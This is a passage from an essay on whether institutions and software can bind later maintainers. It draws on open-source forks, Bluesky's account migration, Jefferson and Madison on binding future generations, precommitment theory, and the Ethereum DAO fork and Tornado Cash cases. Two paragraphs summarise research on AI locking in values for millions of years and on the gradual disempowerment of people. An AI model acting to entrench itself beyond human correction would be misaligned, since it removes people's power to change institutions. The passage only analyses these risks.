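The licence protects only what the maintainers have already published. Whoever owns the copyright in the whole program can release the next version on different terms. In a project such as Linux, thousands of contributors own the copyright in their own pieces, so changing the licence would require nearly all of them to agree or somebody to rewrite their code. This spread of ownership restrains later maintainers in a way that the licence alone does not. The GPL also gives a fork no right to the original's name, website or staff.

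Two recent cases test how much a fork can do. Both involve company programs whose licences let anyone copy and change the code, though neither used the GPL. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, sets up cloud computers from written instructions. In August 2023, HashiCorp moved future versions to a licence that restricts their use in competing products. Firms that had built businesses on Terraform copied the last version under the old licence. In September, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, took on the fork as OpenTofu. OpenTofu had its first stable release in January 2024.

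Redis, a program that stores data in memory for quick access, dropped its open licence in March 2024. Eight days later, the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Several Redis maintainers moved to Valkey.

Both forks have attracted large users, though nobody can count their users exactly because anyone can copy the programs without telling the developers. The investment firm Fidelity, which had more than 50,000 Terraform state files (the records of what the program has set up), chose to move to OpenTofu. Amazon began selling a hosted version of Valkey in October 2024 for 20% less than its equivalent Redis service. HashiCorp, which IBM bought in February 2025, kept its restrictive licence. Redis partly reversed itself in May 2025 by offering its new version under the AGPL, a stricter variant of the GPL that also covers people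 who provide a program as an online service. Competition from Valkey may have contributed to this change, in which case some users who never left Redis also benefited.

These cases support the exit view in one important respect. Amazon paid for Valkey because it wanted to keep selling a popular database without the new restrictions, and it did not need to believe in free software to do so. But conditions were unusually good. A company's database works equally well whichever program its contacts use, so the contacts term in the sum above is close to zero. The early versions of both forks could read existing users' files with few changes, and rich firms stood to lose money if the forks failed. If only hobbyists relied on a program, they would have the same legal right to fork it, but there might be nobody to maintain the fork.

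### The company as a future adversary

Bluesky is a social network, so it cannot avoid the problem of contacts. It had about 48 million accounts on 1 December 2026, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*. Its developers have long said that "the company is a future adversary". Fortune (2025) explains this to mean that the technology must protect users from malevolent future managers by letting them leave without losing their posts and relationships. In a comment quoted by the forum user Blaze, a member of the Bluesky team says that people's trust in the system should not depend on the team, since teams change, and that the system is meant to be useful even if the team adopts "the worst of intentions". Bluesky has already changed its chief executive. Toni Schneider, whom Decoder interviews in *Bluesky’s new CEO wants a big tent, not a bubble*, took over from Jay Graber.

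The design splits a social network into parts that different people can run. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), which describes an independent network for astronomers, explains how the parts fit together under the AT Protocol, the rules that Bluesky and other apps follow. Each user's posts, likes and follows sit on a personal data server. Relays collect the data from all the servers and pass it to apps, which show it to users. A directory records which server currently holds each account. Other people follow an account's permanent identifier, a string of random-looking characters, whichever server holds the account.

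AT Protocol's *Account Migration*, a guide for developers, sets out how a user moves to a new server when the old one cooperates.

1. The old server issues a signed token proving that she controls the identity, and the new server uses it to create an inactive account.
2. She copies her posts, likes and follows across as one file, and then her pictures and videos one at a time.
3. The old server emails her a code. When she returns it, the server signs an update to her directory entry.
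4. The new server checks the update and sends it to the directory, which from then on points to the new server.
5. She activates the new account and deactivates the old one.

She can cancel the move without harm until the fourth step takes effect. Her followers still follow her afterwards, which is how the design is meant to keep *s* near 1.

A server's operator could refuse to sign anything. To leave without the operator's help, a user needs her own rotation key, a secret code that authorises changes to her directory entry. The server holds the only rotation key by default, according to the AT Protocol guide to account recovery. The user can add a higher-ranked key, which can override changes made with the server's key. To do this, she has to type several commands into a terminal and store the key safely, and she also has to make regular backups of her posts. The guide says most users don't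 need to do this. That advice is sensible while the operator is cooperative, but a user who follows it may need the operator's help to leave after the operator has turned against her.

So the right to leave needs maintenance too, by users and by whoever runs the places they might go. People first used the network without any of the company's equipment in 2025, according to *Bluesky Report*, which took a separate data server, relay, app server and app. By late 2026 this was easier. Eurosky's *mu Studio* lists its own data server, relay, directory copy and app server as running in Europe. Blacksky, another independent group, runs its own version of the Bluesky app and a relay that covers the whole network, according to its *List of our services*. Control of the standards is also moving away from the company. In April 2026, AT Protocol's *Kicking off the ATP Working Group at the IETF* announced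 that a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, would take over work on the core rules. The group's initial remit excludes private data and moderation.

The equipment is cheap. In his slides *Interoperation in the AT Protocol Ecosystem*, Bluesky engineer Bryan Newbold puts the cost of a data server at pennies per user per year, a relay at 34 dollars a month and an independent app server at 200 dollars a month. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026), however, says that relays need substantial computing power. It also points out that direct messages still run through a central service that Bluesky operates. A user can therefore take her public posts to another provider, but her private conversations stay with Bluesky.

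Very few people have moved off Bluesky's servers. Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds* counted about 69.5 million identities there on 7 September 2026, including bots and abandoned accounts. Only 21,853, about one in 3,200, had ever left for another provider, and two-thirds of those had joined Eurosky. Other people started out elsewhere. Relays' *A Bluesky client that shows you the network underneath* found 6,067 servers that did not belong to Bluesky, with 552,880 accounts between them, although fewer than a third of all the servers on its list were running at the time. Contented users have no reason to leave, so the low numbers do not prove that exit is useless. But because so few people have left, nobody knows how the system would cope if millions did so in a week.

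They also affect what would happen if the company became hostile. According to bskycheck's *Is Bluesky down?*, posts from the independent servers reach the Bluesky app through Bluesky's own services, so a hostile management could presumably stop showing them. A user who had moved would reach only the people who used some other app. If those were roughly the people with accounts on independent servers, they would make up about 1% of the network. In the worked example, *s* would drop from nearly 1 to 0.01, and the value of having left would fall from about 140 to about 61. Leaving Bluesky is therefore worth most while the company behaves well. It would protect users against a hostile company only if many of them already used independent apps or could switch to them together.

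Some critics think Bluesky's supporters claim too much for it. *Re: Re: Bluesky and Decentralization*, part of an exchange with Newbold, argues that the network is neither decentralised nor federated (run by many independent providers on equal terms), but that "credible exit" is still worth having. Newbold's slides also prioritise credible exit over an architecture in which nobody has to trust anybody.

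### Where there can be only one

The directory is the hardest part of Bluesky to leave, because two directories might list different locations for the same account. In September 2025, the developer behind microcosm, a set of free tools for the network, said that if Bluesky closed public access to the directory, people would be unable to log in to their apps and relays would stop working.

A hostile operator could not forge a change to someone's entry, because only a rotation key can authorise one. But it could drop recent changes, alter their timestamps or refuse to recognise an account. Suppose a user adds her own rotation key on Monday and the operator deletes that change on Tuesday. The server's key is once again the only valid one, so whoever controls the server can take over her identity. Someone with a copy of Monday's directory could show what had happened, but microcosm's developer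 found only three public copies, each run by one person. If several groups then opened replacement directories, these might record different times for the same changes and so differ on which were valid. The groups would have to work together to settle such conflicts quickly.

Bluesky has taken steps to reduce these risks. In March 2026, it gave microcosm's developer a grant to build a full copy of the network's public data (fig, *Introducing Hubble*, 2026). It has also paid to set up an independent association in Switzerland to run the directory. *First steps of the PLC organization* (Public Ledger of Credentials Organization, 2026) reported on 28 September that the association existed but had not yet taken over the directory. The association has no shareholders, and if it dissolves, its members cannot take its assets. Of its five board members, one works for Bluesky and another has a small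 investment in it. The transfer should make the directory less dependent on one company, but users will then have to rely on the board and its successors. Where leaving is impractical, the advocates of exit have resorted to choosing better maintainers.

The same difficulty is more severe for a land registry, because copying its books does not copy the land. After Ethereum's operators reversed the theft of 2016, a minority kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, and people who had held coins before the split could own coins on both. If the farmer's district had two registries with equal standing, a dishonest owner could sell the same field once in each. Both buyers would have valid papers, and careful buyers would soon stop trusting either registry. Someone, probably a court, would have to decide which registry counted, and the other's records would then be nearly worthless.

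Certified copies still help the farmer, but more as evidence than as a means of escape. If the keepers alter her entry, she can show a judge the original wording. She can leave the registry's jurisdiction only by selling her land, and a buyer will pay less if the registry has a reputation for forgery.

The lawyer Eric Alston argues in *Constitutions and Blockchains* that the harder it is to leave an institution, the more it matters how people can change its rules. Americans who dislike one state's laws can move to another, but the same federal Constitution will apply to them there. Blockchain users can often sell their coins and buy others, so they can escape both rules that are too rigid and rules that change too often. Landowners are much closer to the Americans' position. The less they can rely on leaving, the more they need a lawful way to change the rules, but a later majority may be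 able to use the same procedure to remove the promises that protected them.

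## The view that later maintainers should be free to change things

A later majority may have good reasons to remove the founders' promises. It faces problems the founders never imagined, and the founders may have been wrong about some things. Some political thinkers reject the aim of making commitments last because they think nobody has the right to bind people who will live after them.

### Laws that lapse after nineteen years

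In September 1789, while the French were drafting a constitution, Thomas Jefferson, the American minister in Paris, asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. In his letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he said he thought nobody had yet raised the question. He answered no, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have the right to use it and take its produce without owning it outright.

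Jefferson reasoned from single owners to whole generations. When a landowner dies, his land goes back to society, and his heir gets it only under society's laws. Those laws may also make the heir pay the dead man's debts, but the heir has no natural duty to pay them. If he did, one man could spend several generations' harvests in advance, and the land would belong to the dead. A whole generation has no more rights than its members have, and no higher authority exists to make one generation pay what the last one borrowed. Jefferson therefore compared two generations to two independent nations.

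Real generations overlap, so Jefferson had to decide when one ends. He chose the point when most of the adults alive at its start have died. He used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that listed 23,994 deaths by age, and imagined a country where that many people were born each year and died at those ages. The country would always have 348,417 people over 21, and half of them would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that no nation could validly extend a debt beyond 19 years, and that every law and constitution would expire after that time.

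Jefferson tested the rule on an imaginary loan. Louis XV's generation borrows money from Genoa, pays no interest for 19 years and promises 12⅝% a year for ever afterwards. These terms are not unusual, since a 5% loan would cost about that much a year after 19 years of unpaid, compounding interest. But the borrowers spend the money on food and drink and leave the debt to their successors, who in Jefferson's view owe nothing.

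Jefferson thought laws should lapse rather than stay in force until the living repeal them, because repeal is hard. He argued that the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions and bribes distort what assemblies do, and every proposal meets obstacles. This matters when most maintainers are indifferent, because the default then determines what happens to a commitment. Two of the registry's nine keepers support open records and two oppose them. If the other five don't care enough to vote, and any decision takes five votes, neither side can win. A permanent rule would then keep the records open, while a rule that lapsed after 19 years would let them close, with the same nine people in office.

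Jefferson claimed this freedom for all of a nation's living adults, of whom officials are only a few. His argument would support the district's landowners if they wanted to close the records, but it would not entitle nine keepers to close them against the landowners' wishes.

### Silence as consent

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a reply of 4 February 1790, Madison called Jefferson's idea a great one but objected to most of it. He dealt separately with constitutions, laws that make binding promises, and ordinary laws. He argued that a constitution that expired every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age. Each renewal would also stir up new factions, he thought, and a late one might leave the country without a government.

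Madison thought Jefferson's premise was not enough to free the living from inherited debts. Nature may give the living the bare earth, but the dead improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements take on an obligation in return. A nation may also borrow to repel a conqueror who would have oppressed its grandchildren. Madison's test was that the living should not inherit more debt than benefit from their predecessors, though he added that few of the burdens nations had inherited would pass it.

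That test gives sensible results for the registry. The ban on altering entries is somewhat inconvenient for today's keepers, but it lets buyers trust the district's titles. A founders' rule that the head keeper must always come from one family would impose a burden with no benefit.

Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so titles would lapse when the laws did. Madison predicted violent struggles between people who wanted the old titles restored and people who wanted new ones. Land would lose value as the expiry date approached. A farmer who bought a field in year 18 would depend on the next year's vote to keep it, and Madison expected the shrewdest people to profit from this uncertainty.

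Madison relied instead on tacit assent, the doctrine that people accept an established law if they don't object to it. He argued that Jefferson needed it too, because Jefferson assumed that a majority can bind a minority. Madison thought that majorities get this power from an agreement, which must originally have been unanimous. Someone who turns 21 today never made that agreement. If her silence doesn't count as assent, no law the majority passes binds her until she expressly accepts majority rule.

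Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer, took a position between the two. *The Rights of Man* was his answer to the politician Edmund Burke, who had quoted Acts in which the English Parliament, after the revolution of 1688, submitted the people and their posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine called "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of tyrannies. But he did not want all laws to expire. He argued that an old law remains in force because the living could repeal it and do not, and "the non-repealing passes for consent". He objected to laws declared unrepealable, because people who may not repeal a law cannot consent to it by leaving it in place.

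On this view, the eternity clauses in some modern constitutions, which forbid certain amendments altogether, would be wrong. The view is harder to apply to a rule that can be changed, but only with difficulty. If an amendment needs six of nine votes and only five keepers want it, the old rule survives even though most of them reject it, so their failure to repeal it is hardly consent. Madison and Paine can therefore answer Jefferson only if repeal is reasonably easy, but a founder who wants commitments to last will be tempted to make it hard.

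### Tied to the mast

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or forbidding its change. Its defenders often compare it to a story in Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him even if he begged. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who made this comparison. Spinoza wrote that kings usually tell their judges to ignore any royal order that breaks established law, so judges who later defy such an order are still obeying the king, as the crew obeyed Ulysses.

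The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster developed the idea of self-binding, or precommitment, in a 1979 book. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) lists his conditions. A person has to act now to make a certain later decision more likely, and the act must remove an option by changing something in the outside world, since a mere resolution is too weak. A smoker binds himself if he deliberately goes for a long walk in the mountains without cigarettes, but not if he forgets them at home. Elster suggested that voters might similarly use regular elections to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness. On this view, founders who entrench a rule help a community do what it really wants when panic or temptation strikes.

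The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks the comparison with Ulysses fails. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, examines two of his reasons, one of which is that people disagree in good faith. Ulysses knew he would be sane before the Sirens' song and mad during it, so he could tell which of his wishes to trust. Suppose the founders voted six to three for open records and the present keepers vote six to three against. Opinion has shifted, but nobody has gone mad, and there is no reason to call the first vote the registry's true will and the second an aberration. Waldron accepts that whole communities sometimes panic, but he thinks a delay before the final vote would deal with that.

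His other reason is that somebody has to interpret the rule. Ulysses gave his crew an exact instruction and left them nothing to decide. Judges who enforce a right to privacy must first decide what privacy covers, so a community that entrenches the right also hands them part of its judgement. Rothwell describes Waldron's example of a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend, who then decides at midnight whether it is best to return them.

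Waldron also calls it presumptuous to expect later majorities to prey on minorities, which conflicts with Hume's advice to design institutions as if everyone were a knave. He once wrote that anyone who thinks constitutional precommitment is like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast is an idiot. The legal philosopher Waluchow knew of the remark but still found "considerable truth in the Ulysses metaphor".

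By 2000, Elster had given up his suggestion about elections and wrote that no electorate had ever done such a thing. Rothwell quotes his two main doubts. The people who write a constitution may bind others rather than themselves. They may also fail to bind anyone, because a person can entrust his will to something outside himself, but very little outside a society could enforce its commitments. Elster added that a person has a part that plans ahead and can restrain the rest, but society has "neither an ego nor an id", and no group in it has a natural claim to speak for the whole.

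A rule that completely fails to bind successors can't also do them an injustice by binding them. The complaint about binding others assumes that people must choose a commitment for it to be theirs. Rothwell rejects this assumption, holding that the present generation has the commitments it inherited and that a constitution is undemocratic by design. Even if that is correct, the present generation may still ask whether it should keep those commitments.

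*Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes, 1988) opens with the same puzzle of how a government based on consent can rest on an old agreement that is hard to change. As Kis explains it, Holmes answers that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If the voting rule could be revised at every meeting, the losers of each vote would attack the rule and nothing would stay decided. Founders who protect the rule therefore give later generations a power they would otherwise lack. Holmes compared constitutions to grammar, which limits how people may combine words but also lets them be understood.

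Waldron replied that this is not precommitment, because a rule that five votes carry a motion does not exclude any motion. Kis disagrees, arguing that some procedures reach correct decisions more often than others, so even calm and sensible people have a reason to commit to a better one and shut out the mistakes that a worse one would allow. Kis also thinks Waldron's objections would count against the elected parliaments that Waldron supports, since their members are also a tiny minority of citizens who use their own judgement.

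Holmes's argument is most convincing for rules about how to decide, such as the voting rule that nine keepers need to do business. They could do business without promising to keep landowners' letters private, so the promise needs a separate defence.

### Which promises leave room for later choice

Open records do the most to help later generations choose. Landowners who want to reform the registry have to know how it works now, and secrecy would let the keepers hide the failures that justify reform. The promise to keep records open does permanently remove one choice, because later generations cannot take back a document that readers have already copied.

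The ban on altering past entries restricts later keepers less than it seems. They can transfer a field, correct a boundary or apply a new inheritance law by adding entries. They cannot change the old entries, but a generation that wants to right an old wrong will need those entries as evidence. The exception is an entry that does harm just by existing. If the founders had recorded every owner's religion, and a persecuting government later took over the district, decent keepers would want to erase that column.

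Private letters let landowners plan a change that the keepers would dislike. They also let keepers arrange a bribe, and an honest successor who investigates years later may find no record of it. The right to leave protects each owner's future choices but somewhat limits the majority's. Suppose a later majority wants every owner to pay into a fund that compensates victims of forgery. The owners with the safest titles might leave, and the fund could become too expensive for those who stayed.

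How much a promise forecloses also depends on the means of enforcing it, and software can leave no room for exceptions.

### Ropes that nobody can untie

*The Siren Song* (Werbach, 2020) applies the story of Ulysses to blockchains, whose users trust a ledger because nobody can easily change it. But if Ulysses had seen rocks ahead and shouted to the crew to turn the ship, they would have kept rowing, because he had ordered them to fill their ears with wax.

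Something similar happened in November 2017 to customers of Parity, a company that made digital wallets for Ethereum. A user found a flaw in the software and deleted a smart contract on which many of the wallets depended, allegedly to prevent a theft. The owners could no longer spend more than 280 million dollars' worth of ether, although the ledger still listed it correctly, and nobody else gained anything. Ethereum's operators could have repaired the damage with a fork, as they had after the theft of 2016. But Parity's chief executive had co-founded Ethereum, and a rescue would have looked like a favour to insiders. The ether was still inaccessible in the summer of 2018.

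That year, Bitcoin could process at most seven transactions a second, and several large companies agreed on a plan that included doubling the size of its blocks. Critics called the plan a corporate takeover, and the companies' supporters eventually abandoned the increase. Nobody had lost any coins, but Werbach argues that Bitcoin had no good procedure for settling a disagreement about its own rules.

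Werbach says such failures happen because nobody can write a contract that covers every case, and a smart contract leaves no judge to fill the gaps. He wants designers to decide from the start who may reverse an entry in an emergency, who may change the rules, and who chooses those people. He argues that a good commitment is strong enough to guide behaviour but gives way when it absolutely must. After the First World War, for example, several Central and Eastern European governments stopped runaway inflation by making their currencies convertible into gold. By the 1970s, governments were steadier and central banks more skilful, so countries no longer needed that restraint.

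The sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta, whom Werbach discusses, asks why anybody needs a blockchain if trusted people will make the rules anyway. One answer is that delays and divided keys can still limit what those people do, although any six keepers who can rescue a farmer's title can also take it from her.

### The symmetry problem

Suppose the registry also records feudal dues, payments that farmers owe to a lord for the land they work. Jefferson listed such charges among the things a living generation may abolish. One keeper wants to strike out the dues because a farmer has bribed him, and another because she has come to think them unjust. Both would make the same change, so a lock that stops him will also stop her. The harder an institution makes it for its maintainers to act on bad values, the harder it also makes it for them to act on their conscience or on anything they and their society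 learn about right and wrong.

A stronger lock doesn't solve this. Suppose that stopping a bad change prevents 100 units of harm to the district, while stopping a good one causes 300 because an injustice continues. If 80% of attempted changes are bad, a lock that stops every attempt prevents an average of 80 units of harm per attempt and causes 60, so it is worth having. If 70% are bad, it prevents 70 and causes 90, so it is not. A lock that stops only half the attempts, good and bad alike, halves all of these figures, so the conclusions stay the same. Either lock is worth having only if more than 75% of future attempts are bad, and the founders have to guess whether they will be, because the people who will make those attempts have not been born.

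A safeguard can do better than a total ban if it stops more bad changes than good ones. Waldron's delay might do this, because panic fades faster than conviction. Suppose half of all attempted changes are bad, a bad change does 100 units of harm, and a good one brings 300 units of benefit. If a two-year wait stops 90% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones, it prevents an average of 45 units of harm per attempt and loses 15 units of benefit. A total ban prevents 50 and loses 150.

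Holmes's *Can Constitutions Think?* suggests another way to favour good changes. He argues that constitutions exist mainly to correct errors. People hate to admit their own mistakes but are happy to point out other people's, so a constitution should give the power to correct mistakes to people other than those with the power to make them. The registry could let an elected panel of landowners decide on exceptions, so that keepers who wanted one would have to persuade people outside their own group.

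Like extra signatures, the two safeguards don't help much when a whole generation slowly and sincerely changes its mind. The founders and their successors would disagree about whether the change was decay or progress. Paine had no doubt that the living, not the dead, should decide in such cases.

Even on that view, there is a good case for strict limits on irreversible changes. A generation can reopen records that the previous one closed, but not records that it burned. Jefferson's principle of usufruct supports such limits, since someone with a usufruct may use the land and take the harvest but must not use up the land, because others will need it later. The needs of later keepers likewise justify banning the present ones from destroying old entries, but they don't justify a ban on ever changing the registry's fees.

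Some writers have extended this dispute to institutions that machines maintain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could preserve an institution's values for millions of years or more. Human maintainers die, and their successors reinterpret what they inherit. An institution run by AI could keep exact copies of its values, compare the copies to find and repair errors, and consult a preserved version of an original AI system when a rule's meaning was unclear. This would protect the founders' values from successors who didn't share them, but it could also preserve the founders' moral mistakes for just as long.

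*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI took over most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve human interests, and people would have less power to make them do so. On this argument, founders who replaced all nine keepers with perfectly obedient machines would remove not only the keeper who takes bribes but also anyone who might refuse an unjust order.

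## Does software bind people who can rewrite it?

Several systems run on software that was supposed to enforce certain guarantees whatever its maintainers wanted. In five well-known cases since 2016, some of those maintainers, or a government with power over them, wanted to break or change one of the guarantees. Each case tests whether the software hindered them or the guarantee had depended on their goodwill.

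### The DAO and the split in Ethereum

In Ethereum's early days, its official website invited people to "Build Unstoppable Applications". It told developers that users could rely on an application even if its maker lost interest in it, took a bribe or stood to profit from manipulating it. Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, a history by opponents of what happened next, reproduces the passage.

In April 2016, a company called Slock.it launched The DAO, a smart contract that worked as an investment fund. Investors paid ether for tokens, which let them vote on which projects to back. The fund raised ether worth about 150 million dollars, or 14% of the total supply. Its eleven curators, who could veto certain actions, had all worked for the Ethereum project. Under its terms, the code overrode any description of the fund.

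The code that let investors withdraw money had a flaw. *Philosophical Foundations of Cryptocurrency Splits* (Kohn Faran and Granot, 2025) explains that the contract sent the money before reducing the investor's balance. A payment on Ethereum can start a program that belongs to the recipient. Suppose an attacker with a balance of 100 requests a withdrawal of the full amount. The contract checks the balance and sends 100, which starts the attacker's program, and the program immediately requests another 100. The contract has not yet reduced the balance, so it sends 100 again. After thirty rounds, the attacker has 3,000.

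On 17 June 2016, somebody used this trick to take about $60 million in ether, when all ether was worth about $1.5 billion, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). Other estimates are nearer $50 million. The ether went into an offshoot of the fund, where the fund's rules locked it up. Buterin (2016) told users that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker could not withdraw it for about 27 days. Hacking Distributed (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers then used the same flaw to move the remaining money to safety. They secured about 70% of the ether.

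Ethereum's developers first proposed a freeze, in which miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of the fund but no past transaction would be reversed. Szilágyi (2016) explained in *DAO Wars* that miners could vote by slightly raising or lowering the limit on computing in each block, then 4.7 million units. If supporters had lowered the limit to 4 million by a certain block, every miner with the updated software would enforce the freeze, including those who had voted against it. A majority of the mining power was enough to pass the vote. Many miners belonged to large pools, whose operators could vote without consulting them.

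The freeze seemed to have wide support until three researchers found that it would expose the network to attack. A miner often has to run a program to find out whether it will touch the fund. An attacker could send long programs that touched it only at the end, so miners would do all the work, reject the transaction and collect no fee. Lange's *Security Alert* (2016) confirmed the problem, and miners began withdrawing their support within hours. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) concluded optimistically that even a corrupt majority of miners could not keep a chosen contract's transactions off the ledger.

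That left a more drastic option, a hard fork, which is a rule change that old software would not accept. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. Under the proposed rules, all the ether in the fund and its offshoots would move at a set moment to a new contract, from which investors could claim one ether for every 100 tokens. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork, which took place on 20 July, moved about 12 million ether, including the part the friendly hackers had secured, and that about 85% of miners adopted the new software.

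The fork left every old block unchanged, including the entries that record the theft, although people often describe it as rewriting history. The new software added a transfer that the ether's holder had not authorised. The land registry's keepers would be doing the same if they left every past entry alone and added a new one that transferred the farmer's field without her signature. Her saved copy of the root would still match and her inclusion proof would still work, but she would have lost the field. The fork was therefore consistent with the promise that nobody alters past entries, but it violated the promise that only the code determines who can move money.

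### Betrayal or collective decision

The fork's support is hard to measure. Holders of ether could vote on a website called Carbonvote, with one vote per ether, and the result set the default in Geth, the most popular Ethereum program. About 87% of the votes favoured the fork, according to *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019). But Ethereum Classic says that only 6% of all ether took part, that one address supplied a quarter of the votes, and that the vote was announced and finished within 12 hours. Even if that address backed the fork, the other votes were still 83% in favour, so one rich voter did not decide the result. The low turnout is a more serious problem, because it means holders of only about 5% of all ether voted yes.

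The miners' 85% isn't an independent measure of opinion either, because anyone who installed the new version of Geth joined the fork unless they used a setting to refuse it. Some operators presumably supported the fork, and others updated their software as usual.

Those who see the fork as a betrayal point out that Ethereum had promised unstoppable applications and that investors had agreed to let the code decide. Critics quoted by Fortune (2016) complained that influential people who lobbied for the fork had put their own money into the fund. Opponents also thought the fork was unnecessary, because the friendly hackers already had most of the ether and could have kept the thief from withdrawing the rest by repeatedly exploiting the same flaw.

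Defenders reply that most investors were not programmers and did not know the flaw existed. They consider anyone who exploits someone else's mistake a thief, whatever the contract's terms. Kohn Faran and Granot argue that both camps believed in property rights but disagreed about whether the ledger's own rules were the final authority on them. The fork also left dissenters free to keep using the old ledger. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the fork in terms both camps might accept, as an emergency intervention organised by a small group of influential people and then ratified by miners, exchanges, developers and users when they adopted the new software.

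The fork could have been a legitimate decision and still have broken a commitment, much as a legislature can lawfully repeal a right. The fork bears on whether software binds its maintainers because they were able to carry it out, and did so in about a month. Hope and Ludlow regard the fork as evidence that immutability rests on trust in other people. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that one community's ledger can be more immutable than another's even when both run the same software with the same settings.

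Ethereum Classic, the ledger that continued without the fork, is the obvious comparison. In *Stick a fork in it*, Kiffer, Levin and Mislove measured the split by running computers on both networks. Classic lost about 90% of its nodes at once. The puzzle that miners solve to add a block gets easier only gradually when miners leave, so the few who remained produced almost no blocks for nearly a day. The average gap between blocks rose from 14 seconds to more than 1,200, and recovery took two days. Over the next two weeks, some miners seem to have switched back. An exchange began trading Classic's coins three days after the split, and by September they were worth $119 million in total, according to Fortune.

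Classic's users chose it for its immutability, and it has kept that promise for ten years. Participants in a July 2026 community call noted that the attacker's 3.36 million coins were still where the theft had left them (Ethereum Classic, 2026). But by January 2025, Classic accounted for only 0.9% of the two ledgers' combined value. It also now depends on very few people to keep it running. The developer on the call said he was effectively the only person working on its main software, and an organisation that had supported the project was closing down.

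Attitudes on the larger ledger may have changed too. Three years after the fork, The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* described an informal poll that asked how much ether would have to be at risk to justify another intervention. Of almost 14,600 respondents, 63% said intervention was never acceptable. Ethereum's operators had also declined to rescue the owners of the frozen Parity wallets in 2017. That loss was larger in dollars but was only about 0.5% of all ether, compared with about 4% for the DAO theft. The operators could have made the same kind of change both times, so the software does not explain why they made it only once.

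### Tornado Cash: delay without exclusion

In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. Users deposit a fixed amount of ether and later withdraw it to a new address, so outsiders can't easily trace where the money came from. The Treasury said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder stolen money. Tornado's developers had given up the administrator key for its main contracts in 2020, so nobody could switch those contracts off. But Ethereum's operators could still refuse to add Tornado Cash transactions to the ledger.

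Ethereum replaced its miners with validators a month later. Most validators get their blocks from specialist builders, who choose the transactions and compete to have their blocks selected. Services called relays pass the blocks from builders to validators. The biggest relay at the time, run by the company Flashbots, left out transactions that involved sanctioned addresses. According to the monitoring site MEV Watch, relays with such a policy handled about 79% of new blocks at the peak in November 2022. The share fell below half in February 2023 as validators switched to relays that did not filter.

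Tornado users had to wait longer, but they still got through. Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, in *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), found that the average wait for a Tornado transaction rose from 15.8 seconds in August 2022 to 29.3 seconds in November. A simple calculation shows why the delay was so short. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If 79% of blocks exclude a transaction and the rest accept it, the sender waits for 1 ÷ 0.21, or just under five blocks on average, which takes about 57 seconds. Even if 99% of blocks excluded it, the average wait would be 20 minutes. (The measured wait was shorter than 57 seconds, partly because the filtering share was lower for much of the period.)

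Builders filtered Tornado's transactions out of their own blocks for years, so the hope in 2016 that filtering a contract's transactions would be impractical proved too optimistic. But the software did make exclusion much harder than delay. A single builder could delay a transaction slightly, while shutting Tornado out altogether would have required a majority of validators to act together and reject other people's blocks for containing its transactions, which did not happen.

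In November 2024, a US federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's contracts. The law let the Treasury block property, and the judges held that contracts which nobody can own, control or alter are not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The software's developers could still be prosecuted, and a Dutch court had already sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two more serious charges.

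Ethereum's developers have since designed a rule called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL) to reduce the builders' power. It works in three steps.

1. For each block, the software picks 16 validators at random, and each publishes a list of valid transactions that are waiting.
2. The builder has to include the listed transactions, unless the block is full or they are no longer valid.
3. The other validators check the block against the lists and refuse to vote for it if the builder has left something out.

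One willing validator among the 16 is enough to get a transaction onto a list. If 90% of all validators would leave it off, the chance that at least one of the 16 would list it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, for each block. But the third step works only if most of the other validators enforce the lists. FOCIL would therefore take power away from a few builders, but it would not protect users from a hostile majority. Developers left it out of the Glamsterdam upgrade, and early in 2026 they chose it for the next one, Hegotá.

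### Sui: a recovery in a week

Sui is a newer blockchain with a little over a hundred validators. Like Ethereum, it is meant to let only the holder of the right key move a coin. On 22 May 2025, an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, the largest exchange on Sui, took about 220 million dollars, and moved about 60 million of it to Ethereum. Within hours, Sui's validators stopped processing transactions from the addresses that held the remaining 162 million.

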